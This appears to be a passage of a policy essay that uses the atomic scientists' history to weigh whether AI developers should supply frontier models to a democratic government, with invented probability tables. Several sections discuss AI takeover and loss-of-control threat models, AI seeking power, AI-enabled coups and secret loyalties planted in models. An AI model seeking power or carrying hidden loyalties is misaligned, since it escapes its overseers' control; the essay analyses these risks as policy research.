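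The reply also holds for hacking. A model delivered in 2026 can exploit flaws in 2026 software, but defenders with newer models will patch many of them. By 2029, a journalist with an up-to-date phone may be fairly safe from the older model, though one with an old phone may not be.

But the district court found that a deployed model stays exactly as it was on delivery. It becomes weaker only relative to rivals' newer models, and most citizens are not rivals in that sense. They may have a newer chatbot than the secret police do, but it won't give them access to the government's databases or stop an arrest.

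Reading people's records also does not need a very good model, since cheap models could already do it in 2025. An old server that reads 10,000 tokens a second would read 864 million a day. If the file on each donor to an opposition party were 100,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a novel, the server could read the files of about 8,600 donors a day.

The speed of AI progress weakens the case for elaborate controls on the weights. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, and they are already good enough to read a donor's file. A new regime that lost its official model could therefore download another, but it would find it harder to obtain ten years of Americans' location records, already matched to their names. Requiring agencies to delete such records on a schedule would do little harm to a war effort, because a commander fighting abroad rarely needs them. A later government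 could repeal the requirement, as Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census, but it could not recover records already deleted.

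## Did the atomic scientists' decision to arm a democracy keep the bomb safe?

In 1939 and 1940 a small group of physicists, several of them refugees from the Nazis, warned the American and British governments that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Many of them then helped the United States build one. Their decision is the closest precedent for giving a democracy a dangerous technology to keep it ahead of a dictatorship. They feared that Germany might get the bomb first, and they bet that the United States would use its own with restraint and that the people who made it would have a say in how it was used.

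### The German bomb

In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" possible. Einstein had little evidence about Germany, except that it had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. The physicists expected from the start to be consulted, and Einstein suggested that someone Roosevelt trusted should keep the government in permanent contact with them.

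Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because its radiation would kill many civilians. But they also thought that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, so the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one. Because building it would take months, Britain had to start before it knew whether Germany had started.

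This argument needed only a reasonable chance that Germany was building a bomb. But Frisch and Peierls thought about a pound of the right kind of uranium would be enough. If so, Germany could hide the factory. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than 100 times as much, and the United States needed enormous plants in Tennessee to produce it. A German project on that scale would have been much harder to hide or afford.

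According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, Germany started its uranium programme early, in April 1939, and its experiments were still comparable to American ones in late 1940. In January 1941 a German physicist miscalculated and ruled out graphite, a cheap material for building reactors. By mid-1941 German researchers doubted that they could build a bomb. The Americans didn't know about these setbacks, and they were most frightened in the summer of 1942, at about the time Germany stopped treating the bomb as urgent.

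British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied that the Allies could not rely on this until they had explained away every sign to the contrary. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found strong evidence in Strasbourg that the Germans had not got beyond research. The team captured most of Germany's uranium in April 1945.

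The scientists' fear that Germany would build the bomb first turned out to be wrong, but they were right to act on it in 1940. German chemists had discovered fission, the process that powers the bomb, and being second to Hitler could have been disastrous. By the end of 1944, the bomb was no longer needed as a precaution against Germany. But nobody had agreed in advance what evidence would justify stopping, and Groves, who most wanted to finish the bomb, could always ask for more proof that no German bomb existed.

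### Why nearly everyone stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project with the British team. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled that he had wanted the bomb only to deter Germany and had never imagined that the Allies would use it. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

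Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, for this reason. When he asked others why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off arguing about its future until there was peace. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were happy to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

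Rotblat wrote his account 40 years later, and a biographer has discussed other possible reasons for his departure. But Groves supported part of it in 1954, when he testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge of the project. The project therefore had a second purpose that many of its workers did not know about.

Japan became the project's new target, but it did not pose the nuclear threat that the scientists had feared from Germany. Japanese experts had concluded in early 1943 that their country might need ten years or more to build a bomb, so the United States had no Japanese bomb to deter. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat described how the project's purpose gradually changed from deterrence to ending the war quickly. Each step seemed reasonable to people who had already worked on the bomb for years.

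Secrecy also made it harder for anyone to follow Rotblat. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he used concern for his wife in Poland as an excuse. Many other workers did not know they were making a bomb. A scientist who thought the project had outlived its purpose couldn't easily find out who agreed.

### What the scientists advised

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory soon objected. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of other countries, so that the United States could say it had the weapon but had not used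 it.

The scientists were mainly worried about what would happen after the war. They thought that if the United States built the bomb secretly and used it suddenly, other countries would be less likely to trust an American proposal to ban it. If a ban was impossible, they thought the United States should delay even a demonstration, because revealing the bomb would start an arms race and shorten the American lead. They also thought that having more bombs than a rival would not prevent a surprise attack. So they wanted to preserve the American lead but did not think it would keep the country safe for long.

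James Franck, who chaired the group, took the report to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides turned him away. Historians don't know whether Stimson ever read it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The copy that reached his office came with a critical note from Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago project. Army censors later inked out some of the report's sentences.

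Four senior scientists on an official panel (Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi) gave the opposite advice in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wrote that scientists had no special competence to settle political and military questions. The Interim Committee sided with them on 21 June, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

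The panel had a reasonable case against a demonstration. The United States would have only two bombs ready by early August, and a failed demonstration might have encouraged Japan to fight on. Japan did not surrender in the three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, so an explosion on an empty island might not have persuaded it either. But the government largely ignored the panel's advice to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and ask how they could cooperate. In July President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon.

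Szilard tried to reach Truman directly. His draft petition of 3 July, which the Atomic Archive reproduces in *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use the bomb at all in the war against Japan, and 59 people signed it. Szilard softened the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), to win more support. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them, and Szilard and 69 colleagues signed it.

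Truman never saw Szilard's petition, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it through Groves's deputy to Groves. Groves held it until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret. The army also stopped people from circulating it at the Tennessee plants. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller had planned to collect signatures, but later said Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

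Compton also asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists, which the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, conducted in July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to end the war quickly with few American losses | 23 | 15% |
| Hold a military demonstration in Japan, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
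| Hold a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both opponents and supporters of an immediate attack could cite the vote, since 72% of voters wanted a demonstration and a chance for Japan to surrender before full use, but only 13% ruled out military use. The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, because it could mean an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of a naval base.

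The scientists had a say before Hiroshima, but officials chose which of them to listen to. The Scientific Panel reached the committee that had influence over the decision, and the panel agreed with what the committee had already decided. Truman had the authority to reject the scientists' petition, but he made his decision without knowing that 70 of the project's staff had asked him to offer Japan terms first.

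### After the war

The scientists did better in their first public fight. In October 1945 the government supported the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control over all atomic energy. It would also have punished revealing atomic secrets with up to ten years in prison. Garisto's *December 1945* explains that many Manhattan Project scientists thought the bill threatened their whole discipline. They lobbied Congress and spoke to newspapers, and the bill failed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave control to five civilian commissioners.

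That act strengthened civilian control at home, but it also stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, its closest ally, even though British scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952, adding to the number of nuclear powers.

Oppenheimer did much to shape the first American proposal for international control, which would have put all dangerous atomic work under a world agency. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, and the plan went no further. Franck's group might have blamed Hiroshima for the distrust between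 the two countries. But Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have refused whatever the United States had done.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years earlier than American national-security experts had expected, according to Houghton's history of atomic intelligence. Franck and his colleagues in Chicago had predicted that other countries would need three or four years to catch up with the United States. Spies helped the Soviets, above all Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave them detailed designs. Franck's group still judged the length of the American lead better than the officials who had ignored them.

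The Soviet test led to an argument over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. Three of the five commissioners also opposed it. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the United States tested one in 1952. The Soviet Union followed within a few years.

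Oppenheimer, the best-known scientist in government, continued to criticise nuclear policy in public. In July 1953 he wrote in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* that the United States and the Soviet Union were like "two scorpions in a bottle", and called for officials to be more candid with the public. In December President Dwight Eisenhower cut off his access to secrets. After a hearing in 1954, a security board voted two to one against restoring it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that scientists had fought to create, agreed by four to one. The commissioners cited his character and associations, but his opposition to the hydrogen bomb had been among the charges.

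The scientists' bet that making the bomb would give them a say over it therefore mostly failed. Their clearest success was the 1946 act, when they could organise openly and Congress made the final decision. They had much less influence when a president decided in secret about a weapon he already controlled.

### Did the United States show restraint?

Hiroshima and Nagasaki are strong evidence against the bet that a democracy would use the bomb with restraint. Estimates of the dead by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000, most of them civilians. Frisch and Peierls had proposed the bomb as a counter-threat to a nuclear-armed Germany, but the United States dropped it on the cities of a country that had no nuclear weapons. People who think the bombs prevented an invasion of Japan may still believe they saved lives, but many of the makers had a different use in mind.

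The record after that is much better. On 10 August 1945, with another bomb nearly ready, Truman ordered the army not to drop it without his express permission. For the next four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Truman also kept the bombs in civilian hands when the armed forces asked for them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

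The United States gave up little through some of this restraint, since it had only 13 bombs in 1947 and it was unclear whether they could have defeated the Soviet Union. The stockpile grew to about 170 bombs in 1949, 18,600 in 1960 and a peak of 31,255 in 1967. Civilian control weakened as the arsenal grew. By the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the bombs, and Eisenhower had authorised some commanders to use them in an emergency if they could not reach the president.

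Eighty-one years without nuclear war are also only limited evidence that the danger was low. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding it for all 81 years (0.99^81). Several close calls, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, suggest that luck played a part.

Democracy may not explain the restraint either. Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and North Korea have all had the bomb without using it, and the only government to have used it was an elected one. Deterrence better explains much of the period, but it required the United States to lose its monopoly. The history therefore supports giving democracies enough power to deter an attack more than it supports keeping them permanently ahead.

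The scientists bet that a democracy would show restraint with the bomb. They were wrong in 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but it has not used nuclear weapons in war since. A Nazi monopoly would almost certainly have been worse than the American one. But Germany was not close to building a bomb, so the scientists' work did not prevent a Nazi monopoly, and it probably started the nuclear age earlier.

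### How AI differs from the bomb

The US government owned the bomb, its factories and its fuel. A scientist who disliked how the government planned to use the bomb could resign, as Rotblat did, but could not withhold it. An AI developer can set terms before it delivers a model, although the customer may go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Public ownership also made it easier for Congress to pass one law that put the whole technology under a civilian commission. Doing the same with AI would be much harder, because private companies own it and hospitals and banks already use it.

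The bomb is nearly useless against a government's critics. A president cannot use one to find a journalist's source or decide which donors to investigate, so even a perfect record of nuclear restraint would be little evidence that elected governments won't use AI against their own citizens. Secret surveillance after 2001 is a better guide to that danger. The bomb's history is more useful for studying arms races and how experts influence governments.

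Copying a bomb is difficult even with its plans. Fuchs passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years because it had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who stole a trained AI model would need only suitable computers to run it. The Franck Report suggested controlling the bomb by rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but once somebody has used them to train a model, other people can run copies on different chips. A lead in AI could therefore disappear faster than the American nuclear monopoly did.

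A nuclear explosion is unmistakable. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the 1949 Soviet test within days, and everyone would know if a country used a bomb in war. This makes it possible to maintain a taboo against using one. AI has no equivalent line, because an agency can start by using it to translate documents, move on to ranking the people mentioned in them, and later use the rankings to choose whom to arrest or bomb. Each change may look small, and most would be secret.

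The atomic scientists also had an obvious moment to reconsider when Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the first bomb test. AI developers who cite China to justify supplying the Pentagon may never have a comparable moment.

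## How should the danger of a rival autocracy be weighed against misuse at home?

A developer that cites China to justify supplying the Pentagon judges that a Chinese lead is more dangerous than anything an American government might do with the same AI. Both dangers are real, so the judgement depends on the size of each and how much supplying the AI changes it.

### Which danger do people put first?

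Amodei worries most about whoever has the best access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party combines all three, so he ranks it first. He ranks democracies with strong AI second because they normally have safeguards. Other undemocratic countries come third, since some host large data centres that they could seize. AI companies come last because they lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state.

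Nathan Robinson argues in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* that this ranking uses the wrong criterion, because a government can repress its own people without threatening anyone else's. He would rank states by their aggression abroad, and he thinks the United States is far worse than China in that respect, citing Vietnam, the wars after 2001 and the capture of Venezuela's president. The American record is a good reason to worry about what the Pentagon would do with better AI, but the comparison is weaker evidence that China is safe. Until recently China had much less power to use abroad, and it has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force.

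Researchers at Forethought treat a takeover inside a democracy as a leading risk. Tom Davidson introduced *AI-enabled coups* by calling the danger "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". He argues that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, and that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize power first in the United States, or whichever country led in AI. His colleague Rose Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that power could become just as concentrated without a coup. Courts and legislatures developed to work at human speed, she thinks, and a leader with a vast AI workforce might bypass them.

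Others fear losing control of AI more than they fear any government. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi expects powerful AI, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", to improve itself quickly and soon be beyond anyone's control. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI could seek it without having a strange or single-minded goal. Amodei thinks misalignment is a real risk but rejects the claim that theory alone shows it is likely.

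80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also ranks AI takeover first, although the organisation, which gives career advice, rates concentrated power among the world's most pressing problems. But its ratings partly reflect how few people work on a problem, which is useful for choosing a career. A developer deciding whether to supply the government needs to know how likely and how bad each disaster would be, and how much its decision would change the odds.

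### A simple comparison

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to supply a democratic government. Four quantities matter, each measured in percentage points of probability over, say, the next 20 years:

- *R*: how much supply lowers the chance that a rival autocracy dominates other countries.
- *D*: how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophic cyber or biological attack.
- *T*: how much it raises the chance that someone takes over the democracy from within.
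- *A*: how much it raises the chance of a catastrophic accident, including loss of control over AI.

Each outcome also has a harm, written *r*, *d*, *t* or *a*. Supply is worthwhile if

*R × r + D × d > T × t + A × a*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that rival dominance, a catastrophic attack, a serious accident and a domestic takeover would be equally harmful. Giving democratic governments frontier AI cuts the chance of rival dominance by 3 percentage points and the chance of an attack by 0.5, but raises the chance of an accident by 0.5. The changes in attack and accident risk cancel out, so the policy increases expected harm if it raises the chance of a domestic takeover by more than 3 points.

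Changing one assumption at a time moves that limit:

| Change to the example | Largest acceptable rise in domestic takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 3 points |
| No defensive gain | 2.5 points |
| Accident risk rises by 1 point, not 0.5 | 2.5 points |
| Rival dominance falls by 1 point, not 3 | 1 point |
| Rival dominance is half as bad as the other harms | 1.5 points |
| Domestic takeover is half as bad as the other harms | 6 points |
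| Accidents are ten times as bad as the other harms | None; the policy already fails |

The answer depends mainly on how much supplying governments with frontier AI reduces the risk of rival dominance, and on how bad each outcome is. Modest changes to the defensive gain or the accident risk make little difference. But if an accident could mean extinction, as in the last row, half a percentage point of extra risk can outweigh everything else, so people who fear loss of control can reject the policy even if they aren't worried about the president.

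The 3 points are also easy to overestimate, because *R* covers only what supplying the government adds. Much of the protection against Chinese dominance might come from having the best AI industry, which the United States could keep without giving models to spy agencies. Amodei calls blocking sales of chips and chip-making tools to China perhaps the most important single action available, and that doesn't require supplying the Pentagon either. A developer claiming a large *R* needs to explain what the military and spy agencies would achieve with its model that export controls and a strong industry would not.

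Besides military defence, Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Doing so might reduce repression within China, which the definition of *R* excludes. It might also convince Beijing that American AI threatens its survival, and so intensify the race.

Nobody can estimate *R* or *T* to within 3 points. The history of democratic breakdown shows roughly how often democracies fail, but not how much a particular AI contract would change that rate. If each number could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, the formula can support either decision.

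### How bad is each outcome?

Assuming equal harms is convenient, but there are arguments for adjusting them in both directions. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view in his title. He argues that developers train AI to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness in people. He adds that someone who would seize a country is likely to be worse than the average person, and might enjoy revenge or cruelty in a way that an AI would not.

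His argument has a serious weakness, which he acknowledges. If an AI had seized power, its training would already have failed in at least one important way, so its niceness in ordinary use would be poor evidence of how it would rule. Future models may also spend most of their training completing tasks and much less of it learning to treat people well. A commenter on the online version of the essay, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled that several people who had considered the question earlier had concluded that human takeover was probably better.

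The size of this difference can change a policy completely. A commenter on Davidson's introduction to the coups research supposed that an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover only 10% of it. On those assumptions, a human takeover that ended the race and so prevented an AI takeover would be the better outcome whenever the chance of AI takeover was otherwise above 10%.

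The conclusion holds only if a coup would reliably prevent AI takeover, which is doubtful because the plotters' AI might keep the power for itself. 80,000 Hours adds that a struggle to become the sole ruler could make everyone involved take bigger risks, even if having one ruler later ended the competition. The argument also gives no reason to supply a democracy in particular, because if any human ruler were a useful protection against AI takeover, a Chinese one would be too.

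The comparison between a Chinese dictatorship and an American one matters more for the choice between supplying and refusing. Amodei's evidence about China is strong because the Chinese government already runs a surveillance state. An American dictator would inherit a freer society and might face more resistance, at least at first. But Davidson's point about who seizes power applies more directly to someone who has just overthrown a constitution than to an established party. A secure ruler might have less reason to torture dissidents, but 80,000 Hours notes that spite and fanaticism would remain. These considerations don't clearly make either dictatorship worse, so it is reasonable to start by assuming they would be equally harmful.

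### If the leading democracy becomes the autocracy

Rival dominance and domestic takeover are linked, although the formula treats them as separate dangers. If the United States leads the world in AI and then becomes a dictatorship, the world's leading AI power is an autocracy, which is what the entente strategy was meant to prevent.

The risk of dictatorship at home matters more for a country that is already ahead in AI, because that country is more likely to dominate. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of dominating in AI and, if it does, a 5% chance of becoming a dictatorship. The chance of a dominant American dictatorship is then 3% (0.60 × 0.05). Now suppose that supplying the government with frontier AI shifts 3 points of probability from Chinese to American dominance, so that the 60% becomes 63%. If it also raised the 5% to 10%, the chance of a dominant American dictatorship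 would be 6.3%. Supplying the government would then have reduced the chance of Chinese dominance by 3 points but increased the chance of a dominant American dictatorship by 3.3 points.

The break-even level depends on how strong the country was to begin with. These figures use the same 3-point gain and the same 5% starting risk, and again assume that defensive gains and accidents cancel out:

| Chance of American dominance before supply | Risk of dictatorship at which the gain disappears |
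|---|---|
| 30% | 13.6% |
| 60% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 8.4% |

A democracy that is behind its rival can accept more domestic risk for the same gain, because its government is less likely to end up with worldwide power to abuse. Britain was in roughly that position in 1940, but the United States in 2026 has most of the advanced chips and the best models. Anthropic hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the more it succeeds, the more depends on what happens to American democracy afterwards.

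*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. If one of them became a dictatorship, the others would still have AI of their own. Every extra site is another target for theft, and an ally's government could also turn bad. Even so, spreading the technology among allies would help more than an arrangement in which the US government can switch off everybody's access.

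Refusing to supply the government also carries a domestic risk, because the AI stays with the company, whose leaders might use it to gain power themselves. thezvi finds it curious that Amodei, who runs an AI company, ranks AI companies as less of a threat than undemocratic countries that do not develop frontier models. Company leaders could also plant secret loyalties in a model, which is a reason to let governments test it. But 80,000 Hours warns that greater government control over AI companies could prevent a takeover by an executive but make one by an official easier.

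### What difference does one supplier make?

Developers often say that if they refuse to supply the government, a less careful company will. The Pentagon did find other suppliers soon after its break with Anthropic.

But this argument applies to the benefits of supplying as well as the harms. Suppose competitors could provide 90% of what a developer offers. If the developer refuses, the government loses only a tenth of the protection against rival dominance (0.3 points in the example, rather than 3), and the refusal prevents only a tenth of the domestic risk. A developer can't claim the full 3 points for defending democracy while excusing the domestic risk on the ground that someone else would have created it anyway.

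If a supplier is replaceable, it adds less harm and less benefit. When both shrink by the same proportion, a service that was harmful on balance is still harmful, only less so, and the same holds for a beneficial one. Differences between suppliers can change whether the net effect is good or bad. A careful developer might provide a model that makes fewer mistakes or insist on a contract that protects citizens better, but its model might also be better at surveilling them.

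A company's decision to refuse or accept terms can also affect what other companies do. Anthropic's refusal did little to limit the Pentagon directly, but OpenAI strengthened its own published terms within days. If one company's refusal makes a second more likely to refuse, its influence is larger than its share of the work. A respected company that accepts "any lawful use" also makes it harder for the next one to ask for stricter limits.

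How easily a government can replace a company that refuses to supply it also depends on how far that company is ahead of its competitors. When several models are about equally good, the government loses almost nothing if one company refuses. A company far ahead of the others could make a large difference by refusing, but if it agreed, it would give the government a capability that no citizen, court or foreign ally could match.

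Congress faces a different calculation because a law can bind every supplier at once and so affect all 3 points of rival dominance and all of the domestic risk, while a single developer might affect a tenth of each. A developer can therefore reasonably think that its own refusal would be nearly useless and that the country still needs the restriction.

### Harms that may be permanent

The comparison so far ignores how long a disaster lasts. Suppose the harm of a dictatorship grows in proportion to its length. A dictatorship with a 5% chance of ending each year lasts 20 years on average. If AI reduces that chance to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000 years, and the expected harm is 50 times as great. A small chance of a very durable dictatorship could then matter more than a large chance of an ordinary one.

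There are good reasons to think AI could have this effect. 80,000 Hours points out that strikes and uprisings lose their force if machines do the work and the fighting. Many regimes have ended when their dictator died, but AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. Most past declines in democracy eventually reversed, but those recoveries happened when governments still needed people.

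Foreign competition can also end a dictatorship. A regime that dominated the whole world would have no outside enemy to defeat it and no freer country for its citizens to escape to. Permanence therefore makes a takeover of the world much worse, whether it is Chinese or American. This is also a reason against the United States having the largest possible lead, since an American dictator facing strong democracies in Europe and Asia would be less secure than one with no strong rivals.

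Amodei replies that timing matters because the first country to use AI to build better AI might become impossible to catch. He wrote in January 2026 that AI might be building its successors without human help within one or two years. If he is right, a democracy that waited for perfect safeguards could lose its only chance to compete.

The strength of this reply depends on his forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. thezvi, who takes AI risk at least as seriously, gave less than a 10% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. Delaying the government's access by a year to pass surveillance laws would do little harm if the decisive period is ten years away, and much more if it is one year away. But on the shorter timeline, a government that receives the AI without those laws also has less time to correct its mistakes.

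Refusing to give a democratic government frontier AI and agreeing to do so could each be a permanent mistake, so it is better to choose steps that can be undone. A developer that refuses this year can agree next year, unless a rival has pulled far ahead by then. If it delivers a copy of its model, it may never get that copy back.

### Five ways to supply a government

A developer has options between giving a government full access and giving it none. It could offer access only for testing, or offer only defensive tools that find and fix weaknesses in the government's own systems. It could permit military and intelligence use abroad but not at home. It could allow any lawful use, or allow wide use once new laws protect citizens.

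The table applies the formula to all five, assuming equal harms. The numbers are again invented, and full supply is at the break-even point from the first example. The last column shows the result if supply does only a fifth as much to prevent rival dominance.

| Bundle | Rival dominance falls | Defence gains | Domestic takeover rises | Accidents rise | Net benefit | Net benefit with a fifth of the effect on rivals |
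|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Defensive tools only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Foreign use only | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Full supply | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Full supply with new legal checks | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | −0.3 |

Supply with legal checks does best in the main case because of the table's assumption that the checks remove two-thirds of the domestic risk. They would need to remove more than a third of it to beat the foreign-use-only bundle. In the last column, testing and defensive tools are the only bundles with a positive result. Their benefits are smaller but do not depend on the disputed claim that giving AI to soldiers and spies prevents foreign domination.

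The numbers also rest on the assumption that each bundle stays within its limits, which is easier to ensure for some bundles than for others. Testing access is the simplest to contain, because a developer can keep the model on its own servers and end the test on a fixed date. The main danger is that a vague agreement would let an agency use the model for other work during the test.

Defensive tools are harder to contain because they also work for attack. For a tax office or a public hospital, a developer could limit this by running the model itself and returning only a list of repairs. But on an intelligence agency's classified network, the developer could not check that the agency used the model only for defence.

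Permitting only foreign use comes close to what Anthropic offered the Pentagon, and it keeps most of the military benefit. But an agency looking for foreigners' messages may also read Americans' messages, as with Section 702. Nor does it address Robinson's main fear, an aggressive war, since that would happen abroad. Someone who shares that fear should add the risk of such wars to the formula as a fifth quantity, and could find that foreign use is the most dangerous part of the package.

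Full supply would let the government use AI for legitimate work at home, such as finding a terrorist cell or protecting a power station. A ban on all domestic use would lose these benefits. But without new legal limits, full supply would also allow any search of citizens' data that the government's lawyers consider lawful.

The value of the last bundle depends on what the checks are. Amodei, who has proposed several new laws, might support a constitutional amendment too. 80,000 Hours proposes giving Congress and auditors the best AI when it is too dangerous to release widely. This would partly address Hadshar's concern about speed, since an auditor with a comparable model could search thousands of an agency's records in a day, though judges and voters would not decide any faster.

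Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still expect safeguards to help, partly because a leader may never consider a takeover unless an easy opportunity appears. The safeguards have to exist before the AI is good enough to help with a coup. If the government receives the model now and Congress passes a law requiring safeguards three years later, the government has full access without those checks in the meantime.

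A developer could offer testing and defensive tools immediately and publish a list of the laws that would have to pass before it offered more. That would give officials who want the AI a reason to support the laws. But the incentive would be weak if they could get a similar model from a competitor without conditions, so Congress would have to apply the same conditions to every supplier.
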